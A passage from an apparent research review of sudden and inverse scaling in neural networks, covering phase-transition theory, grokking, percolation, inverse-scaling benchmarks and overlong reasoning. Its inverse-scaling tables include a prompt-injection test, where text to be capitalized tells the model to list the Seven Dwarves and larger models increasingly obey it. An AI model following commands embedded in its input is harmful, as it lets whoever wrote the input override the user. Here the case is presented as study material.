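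The researchers looked for individual skills by grouping 10,000 tokens according to which parameter changes would improve each prediction. One group consisted of numbers that continue a sequence, much like the numbered lists that other Pythia models later turned out to learn abruptly. The size of the kth largest group fell roughly as 1/k^1.24, whereas the scaling law for loss implied 1/k^1.08. In this theory, subtracting 1 from the group-size exponent gives the exponent of the scaling law. They put the uncertainty in their measurement at 0.2 or more, so the measurement fits any scaling exponent from 0.04 to 0.44 and only weakly supports the theory.

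### Looking for steps inside the loss

Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, searched for hidden steps without choosing skills to test in advance. They tracked the loss on each token separately and calculated how much of each change came from the parameters moving in a particular direction. Then they grouped tokens whose loss changed similarly along the same direction.

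One of their models was a small transformer that learned to add three-digit numbers. Grouping tokens by their ordinary loss curves largely separated the digits of the answer, because the model learned each digit at a different time, but it did not isolate the skill of carrying a 1. In the best of these groups, 51 per cent of the tokens involved a carry, compared with 97 per cent when the researchers also split the loss by direction. In a model trained on English Wikipedia, the method found groups that matched grammatical patterns, such as "to" and "from" after the first clause of a sentence.

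The method clearly finds meaningful skills, but it provides less evidence that the model learns them suddenly. Kangaslahti and colleagues count a breakthrough as hidden if the sharpest bend in a group's curve comes after the overall loss has levelled off. By this definition, 36 per cent of the groups in the addition task had a hidden breakthrough. But every curve has a sharpest bend, even if it is gentle, so this figure depends on when learning changed pace, not how abruptly.

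Loss can also fall along one direction while it rises along another, so the model's predictions may improve smoothly even when one component of the loss drops suddenly. This seems to happen with carrying, where the ordinary loss curves were smoother than those of the components. The method also takes a lot of compute, and the researchers have used it only on models with up to 40 million parameters.

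### Skills that develop slowly

The best-known cases of sudden learning are not a random sample of what language models learn. Olsson and colleagues studied the one bump in their loss curves. The Pythia models learned four tasks abruptly, and in three of them the model can copy the answer from the prompt. These tasks depend on a few attention patterns and have a single correct next token, so they are weak evidence about how models learn an ability such as summarizing an article. Chen and colleagues add that poor training settings may cause some abrupt changes, and that better settings could remove them.

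Other abilities improve gradually during training even when they seem to jump with model size. *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales* (2022) examined BIG-bench tasks on which scores rose suddenly with model size and found that individual models improved gradually during training. However, scores fluctuated a lot between checkpoints, which could hide small steps.

*From Copying to Composition* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports an especially slow case in OLMo-2-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters. The prompts give meanings to invented word endings, such as "-or" for big, "-um" for one and "-nak" for many. The model is given examples of three of the four possible combinations and has to produce the fourth. For "big many wug", the right answer is "wug-or-nak", but copying the ending of the closest example gives "wug-or-um".

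Early in training, the closest example influenced the model's answer more than the word "many" in the question did. This reversed between 336 and 630 billion training tokens. On a four-option version, the model did no better than guessing until about 1.5 trillion tokens, and it could not write the answer without options until about 3.6 trillion. By then it had trained on over 700 times as much text as the models in which Olsson and colleagues had watched induction heads form. It had learned to use each ending on its own hundreds of billions of tokens before it could reliably choose the right combination.

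The delay can vary for the same task. When Yang and colleagues trained a smaller model directly on these puzzles, accuracy seemed to rise at the same time as the question's influence on the answer, but more closely spaced checkpoints showed that accuracy rose first.

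## Are sudden gains in learning phase transitions in the physicist's sense?

Researchers often call grokking, the formation of induction heads and other sudden gains "phase transitions". Some mean only that performance improves abruptly, while others make the much stronger claim that the mathematics of phase transitions in water and magnets also describes networks.

In physics, a phase transition involves a control parameter, which an experimenter can change, and an order parameter, which describes the state of the whole system. For water, these could be temperature and density. In a first-order transition, the order parameter jumps, as the density of water does when it boils. In a continuous transition, the order parameter starts to change at a critical point without jumping. For example, iron becomes magnetic below a critical temperature, and its magnetization grows from zero as it cools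 further.

First-order transitions can also be delayed. Pure water can stay liquid well below its freezing point if nothing triggers freezing. Physicists call such a state metastable because it survives small disturbances even though another state is more stable. As a result, the transition can happen at different temperatures during cooling and heating, an effect called hysteresis.

Strictly speaking, only infinitely large systems have phase transitions. *Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks* (Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel, 2023) compares this to the way a sum of many continuous functions can approach a discontinuous one. A finite system changes over a range of the control parameter, and this range narrows as the system grows. A steep curve at one size is therefore weak evidence of a phase transition. A better test is to enlarge the system and check whether the curve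 gets steeper.

### A student and a teacher

The simplest network that physicists have studied this way is the perceptron. It multiplies each of N inputs by a weight, adds up the results and answers +1 or −1 depending on the sign of the sum. A "teacher" perceptron with fixed weights labels αN random examples, and a "student" perceptron learns from them. The control parameter is α, the number of examples per weight. The order parameter is the overlap R between the two sets of weights, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are unrelated. Kinzel (1997), in *Phase Transitions of Neural Networks*, gives the probability that the two disagree on a new example as

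ε = (1/π) arccos R.

This generalization error is 50 per cent at R = 0, 33 per cent at R = 0.5 and 14 per cent at R = 0.9.

The error falls smoothly as the number of examples grows if the weights can take any value, but it jumps to zero if every weight has to be +1 or −1. Györgyi predicted this jump in 1990, as did Sompolinsky, Tishby and Seung in *Learning from examples in large neural networks* (1990). According to *Learning by Steering the Neural Dynamics* (2025), it happens at α ≈ 1.245, where α is the number of examples per weight. Below this threshold, exponentially many students agree with the teacher on all the examples, while above it the teacher's own weights are typically the only ones that do.

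Counting the students shows why they disappear so suddenly. Suppose each student has 100 weights. About 2.5 × 10¹⁷ possible students have exactly 85 of them right. Each disagrees with the teacher on 25 per cent of examples, so it has a 75 per cent chance of matching the teacher on each new one. On average, about 50,000 of these students still match the teacher on every example after 100 examples, 36 after 125, and 0.02 after 150.

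A student with 99 weights right is harder to rule out, because it disagrees with the teacher on only 6 per cent of examples. But there are only 100 such students, and on average 0.14 of them still match the teacher after 100 examples. The last wrong students to be eliminated are therefore the many at a moderate distance from the teacher. Once the examples have ruled those out, no closer wrong students remain. With continuous weights, there are always students slightly closer to the teacher, so the error can keep shrinking.

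Mathematicians can also use this kind of count to prove a limit. In *The Transition to Perfect Generalization in Perceptrons*, Baum and Lyuu (1991) proved that 2.0821 examples per weight are enough, and in *Tight Bounds on Transition to Perfect Generalization in Perceptrons*, Lyuu and Rivin lowered the figure to 1.448. The average number of surviving students overstates the typical number, because a few unusual training sets leave a great many. In *Optimal Errors and Phase Transitions in High-Dimensional Generalized Linear Models*, Barbier, Krzakala and colleagues (2017) proved the formulas that physicists had used, which put the threshold at about 1.249.

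### Energy, entropy and getting stuck

Physicists usually describe the jump as a competition between energy and entropy. Seung, Sompolinsky and Tishby (1992), in *Statistical mechanics of learning from examples*, treated training as a noisy process with a temperature T. The student tends towards fewer errors, but noise pushes it towards whatever kind of student is most numerous. When the noise is strong, Kinzel's formula for the free energy, divided by T, is

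(α/T) ε(R) − S(R),

where the entropy S(R) is the logarithm of the number of students with overlap R, divided by N:

S(R) = ln 2 − ½[(1 + R) ln(1 + R) + (1 − R) ln(1 − R)].

After long enough training, the student should be in the state with the lowest free energy. There is only one perfect student, and it makes no errors, so its free energy is always zero. The formula also gives an imperfect state, and the table compares the two.

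| α/T | Weights right in the imperfect state | Error | Free energy per weight, divided by T | Favoured state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 66% | 39% | −0.24 | Imperfect |
| 1.50 | 75% | 33% | −0.06 | Imperfect |
| 1.69 | 79% | 30% | 0.00 | Neither |
| 2.00 | 87% | 24% | 0.08 | Perfect |
| 2.08 | 92% | 19% | 0.10 | Perfect |

In equilibrium, the error jumps from 30 per cent to zero at α/T = 1.69. But the imperfect state persists until α/T = 2.08, and a student can stay stuck in it until then, because leaving requires passing through states with higher free energy. At α/T = 2, the top of this barrier is only 0.0054 per weight above the imperfect state, but the total height grows with the number of weights. With 100 weights, the states at the top are about 1.7 times less probable than the imperfect state. With 1,000 weights the factor is about 220, and with 10,000 it is about 10²³.

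Conversely, a large student that starts with the teacher's weights stays near them even when α/T is well below 1.69. This dependence on where training began is called hysteresis. In *Learning Curves in Large Neural Networks*, Seung and colleagues simulated these perceptrons and found that the theory was accurate at high temperatures and qualitatively correct at low ones.

A student can also miss the solution without any noise. Barbier and colleagues describe a "hard phase" between 1.249 and 1.493 examples per weight, in which the data determine the teacher's weights but the best efficient algorithm they know of does not find them. Logistic regression, a standard classification method, did not reach perfect generalization even near the upper end of this range. The point at which a learner suddenly improves can therefore depend on the learning method as well as the data.

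### When hidden units specialize

Ordinary neural networks have continuous weights. With such weights, the error of a single perceptron falls smoothly, but the error of some larger networks does not. One example is the committee machine, in which several hidden units each give an answer and the majority decides. Schwarze and Hertz (1993), in *Discontinuous Generalization in Large Committee Machines*, calculated that the error of a machine with many hidden units drops discontinuously with both continuous and binary weights.

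The hidden units first have to specialize, meaning that they stop computing the same thing. *The committee machine* (2018) examines a student and a teacher with two hidden units each. With too few examples, the student cannot learn that the teacher's two units have different weights. For one version of this problem, *Mean-field methods and algorithmic perspectives for high-dimensional machine learning* (2021) puts the start of specialization at α ≈ 2.04. This transition is continuous, so the units begin to differ without a jump. It requires at least two hidden units, and they must be nonlinear.

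Some multilayer networks also memorize before they generalize. The parity machine multiplies the answers of its hidden units instead of taking a vote. Kinzel describes how it can perfectly fit a number of examples proportional to N and still do no better than guess on new ones. Above a critical number of examples, its error drops suddenly. *Jamming in multilayer supervised learning models* (2018) describes a metastable state beyond a similar threshold, in which the student is still "learning by heart" although a solution that generalizes exists. This resembles the delay before generalization in grokking, but here the control parameter is the amount of data, not training time.

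Saad and Solla (1995) and others studied how such networks change during training when each example is used only once. In Kinzel's example, with three hidden units in both student and teacher, the error falls quickly, stays almost constant for a long time and then drops again. During the plateau, the student's hidden units are nearly interchangeable. Training pulls the network towards this state from almost every direction and pushes it away only very weakly, along one or a few directions.

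A small difference that grows exponentially is enough to produce a long wait followed by a fast change. Suppose that the difference between two hidden units starts at 0.001 and doubles every 100 steps. After 700 steps it is only 0.13, but after 1,000 it is about 1. The difference doubled at the same rate throughout, and no control parameter crossed a critical value.

*Phase transitions in soft-committee machines* describes specialization transitions in equilibrium as counterparts of the plateaus seen during training, and attributes both to the same symmetry. But Inoue, Park and Okada, in *On-Line Learning Theory of Soft Committee Machines with Correlated Hidden Units*, found that plateaus disappear at low enough learning rates under natural gradient descent, which rescales each step according to how the weights affect the output. The plateau therefore depends on the training method, and its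 end is not necessarily a phase transition.

### Attention and grokking

*A Phase Transition between Positional and Semantic Learning in a Solvable Model* (Cui, Behrens and colleagues, 2024) extended the student–teacher method to attention. Each "sentence" has two tokens, and each token is a random list of d numbers. The teacher mixes the tokens partly according to position and partly according to content. The student has a single attention layer, and the control parameter is the number of training sentences divided by d.

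The training loss has two minima. At the positional minimum, the student's attention depends largely on position, and at the semantic minimum it depends largely on content. The positional minimum has the lower loss when there are few training sentences, and the semantic minimum has the lower loss above a critical number. The error on new sentences drops noticeably at that number. With fewer sentences, the attention layer did worse than a simple model that used only positions. Simulations matched the theory better as d and the number of sentences grew together, as expected if the transition is sharp only in the limit of infinite size.

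However, the theory only establishes which minimum is lower. Gradient descent from random weights could end in either one or get stuck somewhere else. Cui and colleagues reached the semantic minimum by starting training at the teacher's weights, which a real learner does not have.

Rubin and colleagues applied similar methods to grokking in two-layer networks. Their order parameter is the overlap between a hidden unit's weights and a feature of the teacher. At first it fluctuates around zero in every unit. Past a critical point, some units abruptly specialize in the teacher's feature while the rest do not, much as droplets of water form in vapour. Later all the units specialize.

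Rubin and colleagues trained networks on a teacher's rule with a linear part and a cubic part. They used 200 networks at each of several sizes, starting from 700 hidden units, 150 inputs and 3,000 examples. As they increased all three together and adjusted the weight decay to match, the networks learned the cubic part more abruptly. This kind of test distinguishes a phase transition from a merely steep curve. The networks also learned the cubic part from 3,000 examples, whereas Rubin and colleagues estimate that a network with fixed features would need about 500,000.

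Even here, a jump in each unit need not cause a jump in the network's error. In their calculation for modular addition, the mixed phase begins when the noise falls to about 0.227 and ends at about 0.175. The error declines gradually by 30 per cent over that range, because more and more units switch.

The theory also leaves out much of what makes grokking puzzling. It describes networks after training has settled and varies the noise, the amount of data or the width instead of training time. Its main approximation removes the difference between training and test performance, although Rubin and colleagues report the same changes in features with finite datasets, where that difference exists.

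Luo, Gagné and colleagues (2026) address training time in *A Stochastic-Geometric Theory of Scaling Laws in Grokking*. In their model, the starting weights lie on a thin outer shell, with a shell of memorizing solutions inside it and a core of generalizing solutions at the centre. Weight decay and the randomness of training carry the network inwards, and grokking ends when the network first reaches the core. The theory predicts how the delay depends on the learning rate, the batch size and the strength of weight decay, and the researchers tested it on modular arithmetic and on combining rearrangements of five objects. In this account, grokking resembles escape from a metastable state more than an equilibrium transition, because the control settings stay the same throughout the run.

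### Connected facts and simple solutions

In 2024 Ekdeep Singh Lubana and colleagues proposed percolation, a continuous transition, as a model of emergence. In their model, objects and properties are points, and an object is linked to a property if they appear together in the training data. When there are few links, the points form only small, separate clusters. Once the number of links exceeds the square root of the product of the number of objects and the number of properties, one large cluster starts to form.

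With 1,000 objects and 1,000 properties, the threshold is 1,000 links out of a possible million. The largest cluster covers about 18 per cent of the points at 1,100 links and 58 per cent at 1,500. A model that can reason along links could then suddenly answer questions about many pairs it has never seen. Quadrupling the number of properties should double the threshold. Lubana's team trained transformers on an artificial language and found that the point where performance rose sharply shifted with the structure of the data, as the percolation model predicts. This supports the percolation model better than a good fit to a single curve would, but it does not show that the networks store facts as links.

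Singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed, explains why a learner might switch from a simple solution to a more accurate one. It considers a learner that weighs all possible parameter settings by how well they fit n examples. The free energy of a group of similar solutions is roughly

nL + λ ln n,

where L is their average loss per example and λ measures their complexity. A solution has a low λ if many changes to its parameters barely affect the output. Suppose that a crude solution has λ = 20 and an accurate one has λ = 100 but a loss that is lower by 0.01. The learner favours the crude solution until n reaches about 91,000 and the accurate one after that. As in the perceptron, the preferred solution changes abruptly although the formula is smooth. But gradient descent follows a single path and does not weigh all settings, so a training run may switch much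 later or not at all.

### Do language models show the same signs?

Most of these theories describe how idealized networks at equilibrium change with the amount of data, whereas claims about language models usually concern training time or model size. Training time is easy to relate to data when a model sees each example only once, because every step then adds new data. The assumption of equilibrium is a bigger problem, since developers stop training long before a language model could settle into its most favourable state.

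Model size is an awkward control parameter because it is also the size of the system. A physicist can study larger blocks of iron at a fixed temperature, but a network can't grow while its number of parameters stays fixed. To test for a phase transition, researchers would have to enlarge the task along with the network, use the ratio between them as the control parameter, and check whether performance rises over a narrower range of that ratio as both grow. Physicists call this finite-size scaling, and Zhao includes it among the tools for analysing emergence.

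The table compares the evidence for three signs of a first-order transition. The last column refers to the hundreds of small transformers whose scores fell into two clusters across seeds.

| Sign | Binary perceptron | Two-layer networks of Rubin and colleagues | Attention layer of Cui and colleagues | Transformers with many seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two coexisting states | Yes | Yes, in different hidden units | Yes, as two minima | Two clusters of runs |
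| Sharper change in larger systems | Yes, in theory | Yes, in experiments | Simulations approach the theory for infinite size | Not tested with a task that grows too |
| Hysteresis | Yes, in theory | Not reported | The result depends on the starting weights | Not tested |

The two clusters suggest a phase transition, but random starting weights can also lead runs to different solutions without one. In a first-order transition at equilibrium, both states would be common only in a range near the threshold, and that range would shrink as the network and task grew together.

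In the Pythia models, the larger ones learned to copy earlier on average, which contradicts the simplest version of the analogy. In that version, a skill arrives late because the model is stuck behind a barrier that grows with the number of weights, so larger models should stay stuck for longer. The comparison isn't exact, because the task stayed the same while the models grew, but developers also compare language models this way.

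*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) treats the work of Rubin and colleagues as the firmest basis for calling discontinuities in training genuine phase transitions, and argues that the framework extends naturally to language models. It also says they demonstrated hysteresis, but their main text reports mixed phases and increasing sharpness, not a test in which they raised the control parameter and then lowered it.

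Varma and colleagues did half of such a test when they took a network that had grokked and trained it further on less data until it stopped generalizing. The other half would be to train new networks on the same small datasets for equally long. If the old network kept its general rule on datasets too small for new networks to learn it, the outcome would depend on the direction of the change. Researchers would then have to train both kinds of network for much longer and check that the gap remained, since the old network might just be slow to lose the rule, or the new ones slow to learn it.

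## Why do larger models sometimes get worse before they get better?

In most of the cases that started the debate about emergent abilities, scores stayed flat and then rose as models grew. On some tasks, however, larger language models have done worse than smaller ones, which researchers call inverse scaling. When scores recover in still larger models, the curve is U-shaped. These dips seem to contradict the idea that understanding grows steadily with scale.

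### A contest to find tasks that larger models fail

*Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) reports the results of the Inverse Scaling Prize, a public contest to find tasks on which larger models do worse. The organizers tested the 99 submissions on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind, including some that entrants could not access, so that nobody could win by exploiting the quirks of one model family. They also had people check samples of the answers, because if "true" and "false" were swapped in the answer key, larger models could score worse by being right more often. Eleven tasks won $5,000 each, but none won a larger prize, mainly because the entries did not show convincingly enough that the failures would matter in practice.

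| Proposed cause | Task | Example | Right answer | Tempting answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong prior | Resisting Correction | Copy a sentence containing the misspelling "prios" | prios | priors |
| Strong prior | Memo Trap | Finish "Absence makes the heart grow" so that it ends in "heavy" | heavy | fonder |
| Strong prior | Redefine | π now means 462. What is its first digit? | 4 | 3 |
| Strong prior | Prompt Injection | Capitalize a sentence that tells the model to list the Seven Dwarves instead | The sentence, capitalized | The dwarves |
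| Unwanted imitation | Modus Tollens | If John has a pet, he has a dog. He has no dog. Does it follow that he has no pet? | Yes | No |
| Distractor task | Pattern Match Suppression | Give A, B, A, B, A an unexpected ending | A | B |
| Distractor task | NeQA | Is a beagle *not* a type of dog, or of pigeon? | Pigeon | Dog |
| Distractor task | Sig Figs | Round 93786.33378597 to two significant digits | 94000 | 93786.33 |
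| Distractor task | Into the Unknown | Eric had everything for fish tacos but grilled the fish. Which fact helps explain why? | A guest had a gluten allergy | No ingredients were missing |
| Misleading examples | Hindsight Neglect | Was it right to take a bet with a 94% chance of losing $50 and a 6% chance of winning $5, if it won? | No | Yes |
| Misleading examples | Repetitive Algebra | Solve −11 = c − 50, after nine examples with the answer 39 and one with 35 | 39 | 35 |

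The first proposed cause is that larger models have stronger expectations from their training text and follow them even when the prompt asks for something else. Larger models may also be better at imitating human mistakes, such as rejecting a valid argument. A third proposed cause is that some tasks contain or resemble an easier task, called the distractor, which models learn first. Finally, the examples in a prompt can be correct and still suggest the wrong rule. In Hindsight Neglect, every good bet in the examples wins and every bad one loses, so a model may learn to judge bets by their outcome.

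Small models can outscore larger ones without having an ability that the larger ones lack. In the Modus Tollens task, the right answer is always "yes", so a model that always answers yes gets full marks. Many small models scored close to 100 per cent and many larger ones close to zero, but this may only reflect a change in the answer models tended to give.

### PaLM's partial recovery

Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, gave the same prompts to four PaLM models. The largest was trained with about five times as much computation as any model in the contest. The table shows accuracy in per cent, except for Prompt Injection, where the score is a loss and lower is better. The last two columns show the largest model's scores after it saw one solved example, without and with step-by-step reasoning.

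| Task | 1 billion | 8 billion | 62 billion | 540 billion | Classed as | 540 billion, one example | 540 billion, example with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeQA | 44 | 46 | 29 | 40 | U-shaped | 53 | 89 |
| Memo Trap | 55 | 34 | 31 | 40 | U-shaped | 58 | 83 |
| Modus Tollens | 100 | 0 | 58 | 76 | U-shaped | 51 | 100 |
| Resisting Correction | 93 | 73 | 77 | 83 | U-shaped | 98 | 98 |
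| Sig Figs | 41 | 38 | 27 | 60 | U-shaped | 74 | 33 |
| Hindsight Neglect | 47 | 20 | 45 | 88 | U-shaped | 84 | 97 |
| Repetitive Algebra | 22 | 40 | 45 | 91 | Positive | 90 | 65 |
| Pattern Match Suppression | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Inverse | 24 | 52 |
| Into the Unknown | 50 | 50 | 36 | 37 | Inverse | 48 | 83 |
| Redefine | 72 | 65 | 57 | 44 | Inverse | 69 | 71 |
| Prompt Injection (loss) | 0.3 | 1.8 | 2.2 | 1.7 | Inverse | 0.4 | – |

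Scaling became U-shaped on six tasks and stayed inverse on four, while accuracy on Repetitive Algebra rose throughout. But "U-shaped" overstates the recovery on four of the six tasks, where the largest model still scored lower than the smallest. On the other two, Sig Figs and Hindsight Neglect, it scored clearly higher. The classification is also slightly inconsistent, since the largest model improved on Prompt Injection, which counts as inverse.

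Prompting changed the results as much as size did. Adding one solved example to the prompt turned all four inverse curves into U-shaped or flat ones, although scores on Pattern Match Suppression stayed near zero when the researchers used the same example for every question instead of a random one. Compared with the original prompts, an example with reasoning more than doubled the largest model's accuracy on NeQA and Into the Unknown but nearly halved it on Sig Figs. The drop may be partly because the researchers graded these answers by exact match instead of comparing the options' probabilities. The model's parameters stayed the same, so the low scores on NeQA cannot mean that it was unable to handle "not".

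Wei and colleagues suggest that small models can do neither the distractor task nor the real one, medium-sized models do the distractor task, and large models do the real one. They call this explanation speculative and did not test it. In the contest's other model families, the order was reversed on Prompt Injection. Performance first improved with scale, as models learned to copy the input, and then got worse as they began to follow the commands inside it.

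### Two improving skills and one falling score

Zhang, Yasunaga and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Positive Scaling*, worked out the distractor explanation for negated questions. Answering one takes two skills. Let q be the chance that a model knows the answer to the plain question, and n the chance that it applies the negation by switching to the other option. When there are two options, the model is right if it does both or neither, because two mistakes cancel out. If the skills are independent, its accuracy is

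qn + (1 − q)(1 − n).

A model with q and n both at 0.5 scores 0.50. A model with q = 0.9 and n = 0.1 answers most of the plain questions correctly but usually fails to apply the "not", so it scores 0.18. With both at 0.95, the score is 0.91.

Accuracy can dip even if neither skill ever declines. In these three cases, skill at negation (n) falls from 0.5 to 0.1, but the dip doesn't depend on that fall, because when q is 0.5, accuracy is 0.50 whatever n is. In this invented series, both skills improve at every step.

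| Model size | Knows the plain answer (q) | Applies the negation (n) | Accuracy on negated questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.70 | 0.08 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| 4 | 0.93 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.91 |

While n is below one half, every increase in q lowers the score. The third model has the lowest accuracy but has learned far more than the first, and reversing all its answers would make 82 per cent of them correct.

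GPT-3's results follow the left half of this curve. From the smallest of four sizes to the largest, its accuracy was 44, 47, 61 and 76 per cent on plain questions, and 54, 54, 36 and 33 per cent on their negated versions. The drop is probably larger than it would be on typical negated questions, because Zhang and colleagues drew their 100 test questions from sets on which plain accuracy clearly rose with size.

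Zhang and colleagues also measured how well models could tell negated questions from plain ones. Between two successive versions in a series of GPT-3 models with further training, this rose from 51 to 95 per cent, and accuracy on negated questions rose from 31 to 56 per cent. Accuracy turned upward as predicted, but by less than the formula implies. They convert the 95 per cent into n = 0.9, and the newer version answered 94 per cent of the plain questions correctly, so the formula gives 85 per cent accuracy on negated questions, not 56. The model could apparently notice a negation without applying it. The researchers claim only to explain the curve's shape, which is about as much as the data support.

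Zhang and colleagues provided better evidence about the cause by fine-tuning GPT-2 models of different sizes on film reviews, each followed by a statement that the review does, or does not, suggest a good or bad film. When 0.01 per cent of the statements were negated, larger models did worse on negated statements. At 0.1 per cent, performance fell and then rose with model size, forming a U-shaped curve, and at 1 per cent it rose with size. Training for longer had a similar effect to raising the share of negated statements. The size at which a model starts to handle "not" therefore depends on how often the word appeared in such statements during training.

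### Opposite trends that cancel out

A flat average can also hide a dip. Suppose four models of increasing size score 40, 50, 45 and 70 per cent on the easy half of an exam, and 20, 10, 15 and 40 on the hard half. Their overall scores are 30, 30, 30 and 55. Someone who saw only the overall scores would conclude that nothing changed until the last model.

Wu and Lo (2024), in *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, found this pattern in 56 models on six multiple-choice tasks, including MMLU. They used a continuous metric, a version of the Brier score that depends only on the right option's share of the probability. As training computation increased, scores on hard questions fell and then rose, while scores on easy questions rose, fell and rose again. The average score jumped at about the point where the easy questions started to improve for the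 second time. One hard MMLU question asks where heat "doesn't" flow. On average, the smaller models gave a probability of 0.18 to the right answer and 0.29 to an option that would be right without the negation.

Wu and Lo's grouping of the questions may produce part of the pattern. They defined difficulty by the average scores of the models below the jump, and the same scores form the early part of each curve. The weakest of these models are close to guessing, so the hardest group will contain many questions that the stronger ones happened to get confidently wrong. Even if those errors were random, scores in that group would fall at first and then recover in larger models, which were not used to group the questions. The dip on easy questions is harder to explain this way, because it began before the jump. Grouping the questions by the scores of half of the smaller models and plotting the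 scores of the other half would show how much of the pattern is real.

Wu and Lo also fitted separate curves to the easy and hard questions, using only models below the jump, and averaged the two curves to forecast the performance of larger models. This predicted the rise on MMLU, which a standard S-shaped curve missed. But they had chosen the type of curve for each group after seeing the overall pattern, so the test was easier than a real forecast.

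### Do newer models still fail these tasks?

McKenzie and colleagues report that GPT-4 did well on Modus Tollens, Into the Unknown, Hindsight Neglect and Repetitive Algebra, but scored below every GPT-3 model on Memo Trap. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) tested Claude Sonnet 4, o4-mini and o3, which reason before they answer, on nine of the tasks. All three scored above 98 per cent on Modus Tollens, and their accuracy on Hindsight Neglect and Repetitive Algebra was mostly near perfect. The comparison does not separate the effect of size from that of training models to reason.

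Memorized text still misleads newer models. In *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025), Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues tested eleven models on 25 famous logic puzzles and 149 altered versions. The models solved nearly all the originals but did significantly worse than people on the altered ones. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) reports lower scores on puzzles changed so that the answer was obvious. In *The Riddle Riddle* (2026), models that had memorized more riddles did better on the originals and worse where the memorized answer no longer applied. These results fit the first of the four proposed causes, but they do not show that the problem grows with size within a model family.

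Negation also remains difficult for some models. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (Elkins and Chun, 2026) found that open-source models endorsed prohibited actions 77 per cent of the time under simple negation and every time under compound negation.

*On the Limits of Scale* (2026) gives more direct evidence about size by comparing open models that process both images and text. On a minority of question types, the larger of two models did worse. When the researchers retested all 375 such cases with step-by-step reasoning, the larger model still did clearly worse in 96 and did better in 101. Some recovery was likely by chance alone, because they had picked cases in which the larger model had done badly. The same selection problem affects *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026), in which small models averaged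 66 per cent and large ones 42 per cent on the 115 problems, out of 1,485, where small models had done better.

### When longer reasoning lowers accuracy

Developers can also give a model more computation by letting it reason for longer before it answers. This usually helps, but Gema and colleagues designed tasks on which it lowers accuracy. In one prompt, the question is how many games there are, given a board game, a video game and some irrelevant probabilities. Claude Opus 4 answered 2 without reasoning. After long reasoning, it multiplied a stray 13 per cent by 2 and answered 26. On questions of this kind, its accuracy fell from almost 100 per cent to between 85 and 90.

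In another task, models predicted students' grades from their habits. Study time was the best predictor, but as Claude Opus 4 reasoned for longer, its predictions depended more on sleep and stress. Giving it examples of students with their grades largely corrected this.

The researchers studied the length of reasoning either by asking the model for a certain amount or by letting it answer each question five times and comparing its shorter and longer attempts. With five distracting statements in the prompt, DeepSeek R1's accuracy on the counting task fell from 70 to 30 per cent between its shorter and longer attempts, but not when the researchers asked for more reasoning. Comparing attempts is weaker evidence that length causes errors, since a model may write more when an attempt has already gone wrong.

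On the nine tasks from the contest, longer reasoning mostly helped or made no difference, so the two kinds of inverse scaling seem to have largely different causes. One failure was similar, though, in that models tried to solve a famous paradox when a trivial question resembled it. OpenAI's o3 did better when extra distractors made the paradox harder to recognize.

The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a common pattern in which accuracy rises with the length of reasoning, peaks and then falls. *When More Thinking Hurts* (Zhou, Ling and colleagues, 2026) reports such a peak for DeepSeek-R1-32B on 60 competition problems, with accuracy of 55.8 per cent at 12,000 tokens and 54.9 per cent at 16,000, a drop of about half a problem. The paper also counts 61 changes from right to wrong after 8,000 tokens and 43 from wrong to right. On 60 problems,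 these changes would lower accuracy by 30 points, but the reported accuracy rises by one point over the same range, so the study is weak evidence for the pattern.

In *Thinking Past the Answer*, Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026) made models answer after every step of their reasoning, mostly on questions about images. Stopping at the first right answer would have raised accuracy by nearly 10 points on average. But this requires already knowing the right answers, and some of the early successes may be luck. Ten random guesses among four options include the right one 94 per cent of the time. However, models reached a right answer and then finished with a wrong one more often on open-ended questions (24 per cent) than on multiple-choice ones (11 per cent), the opposite of what lucky guesses would produce.

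### Does a lower score mean less understanding?

Inverse scaling refutes the simplest idea of steady growth, that a larger model does at least as well on every task. The usual reply is that some component of the task was improving all along, much as a child who starts saying "goed" instead of "went" has learned a rule. GPT-3's results on negated questions support this reply. Zhang and colleagues measured plain and negated questions separately and found that scores rose on the plain questions and fell on the negated ones.

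However, a component can improve without the model understanding the task better. A model that answers "dog" to the beagle question may know more about beagles than a smaller model that guesses, but it understands the question no better. In Memo Trap, larger models get better at remembering famous phrases, which may involve no understanding at all.

The reply is also too easy to make if nobody measures the component skill, because one can imagine an improving skill behind any falling curve. Some dips may not involve such a skill. In the experiments with many seeds, for example, wider networks became less likely to learn to count. Wei and colleagues list a distractor for each of the eleven tasks but did not test models on the distractors separately. Zhang and colleagues did test the two skills separately for negation, but together the skills predicted a much stronger recovery than the models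 showed.

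## Do people and animals learn gradually, or do averages hide sudden learning?

When researchers trained many copies of a network with different seeds, the smooth average hid the fact that each run had either acquired an ability or missed it. Psychologists had met the same problem decades earlier. Their learning curves usually rose smoothly, but each point averaged many animals or people. *Slow or sudden* (2022), a review of learning curves in neuroscience, reports that Krechevsky insisted in the 1930s on studying "the actual individual as an individual". Most researchers instead moved to larger groups of small animals and averaged the results.

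### What an average can hide

Sidman (1952) pointed out that a group's average curve can have a different shape from its members' curves. Hayes (1953) proposed lining up learners by the moment they mastered the task, instead of by the start of training, so that averaging would not smooth out a sudden change. *One Giant Leap for Categorizers* (2015) recounts Estes's (1956) warning that a mean curve alone cannot reveal how individuals learn, because infinitely many kinds of individual curve could produce it. Estes did not want psychologists to give up averages, since a theory of individual learning still predicts what the average should look like.

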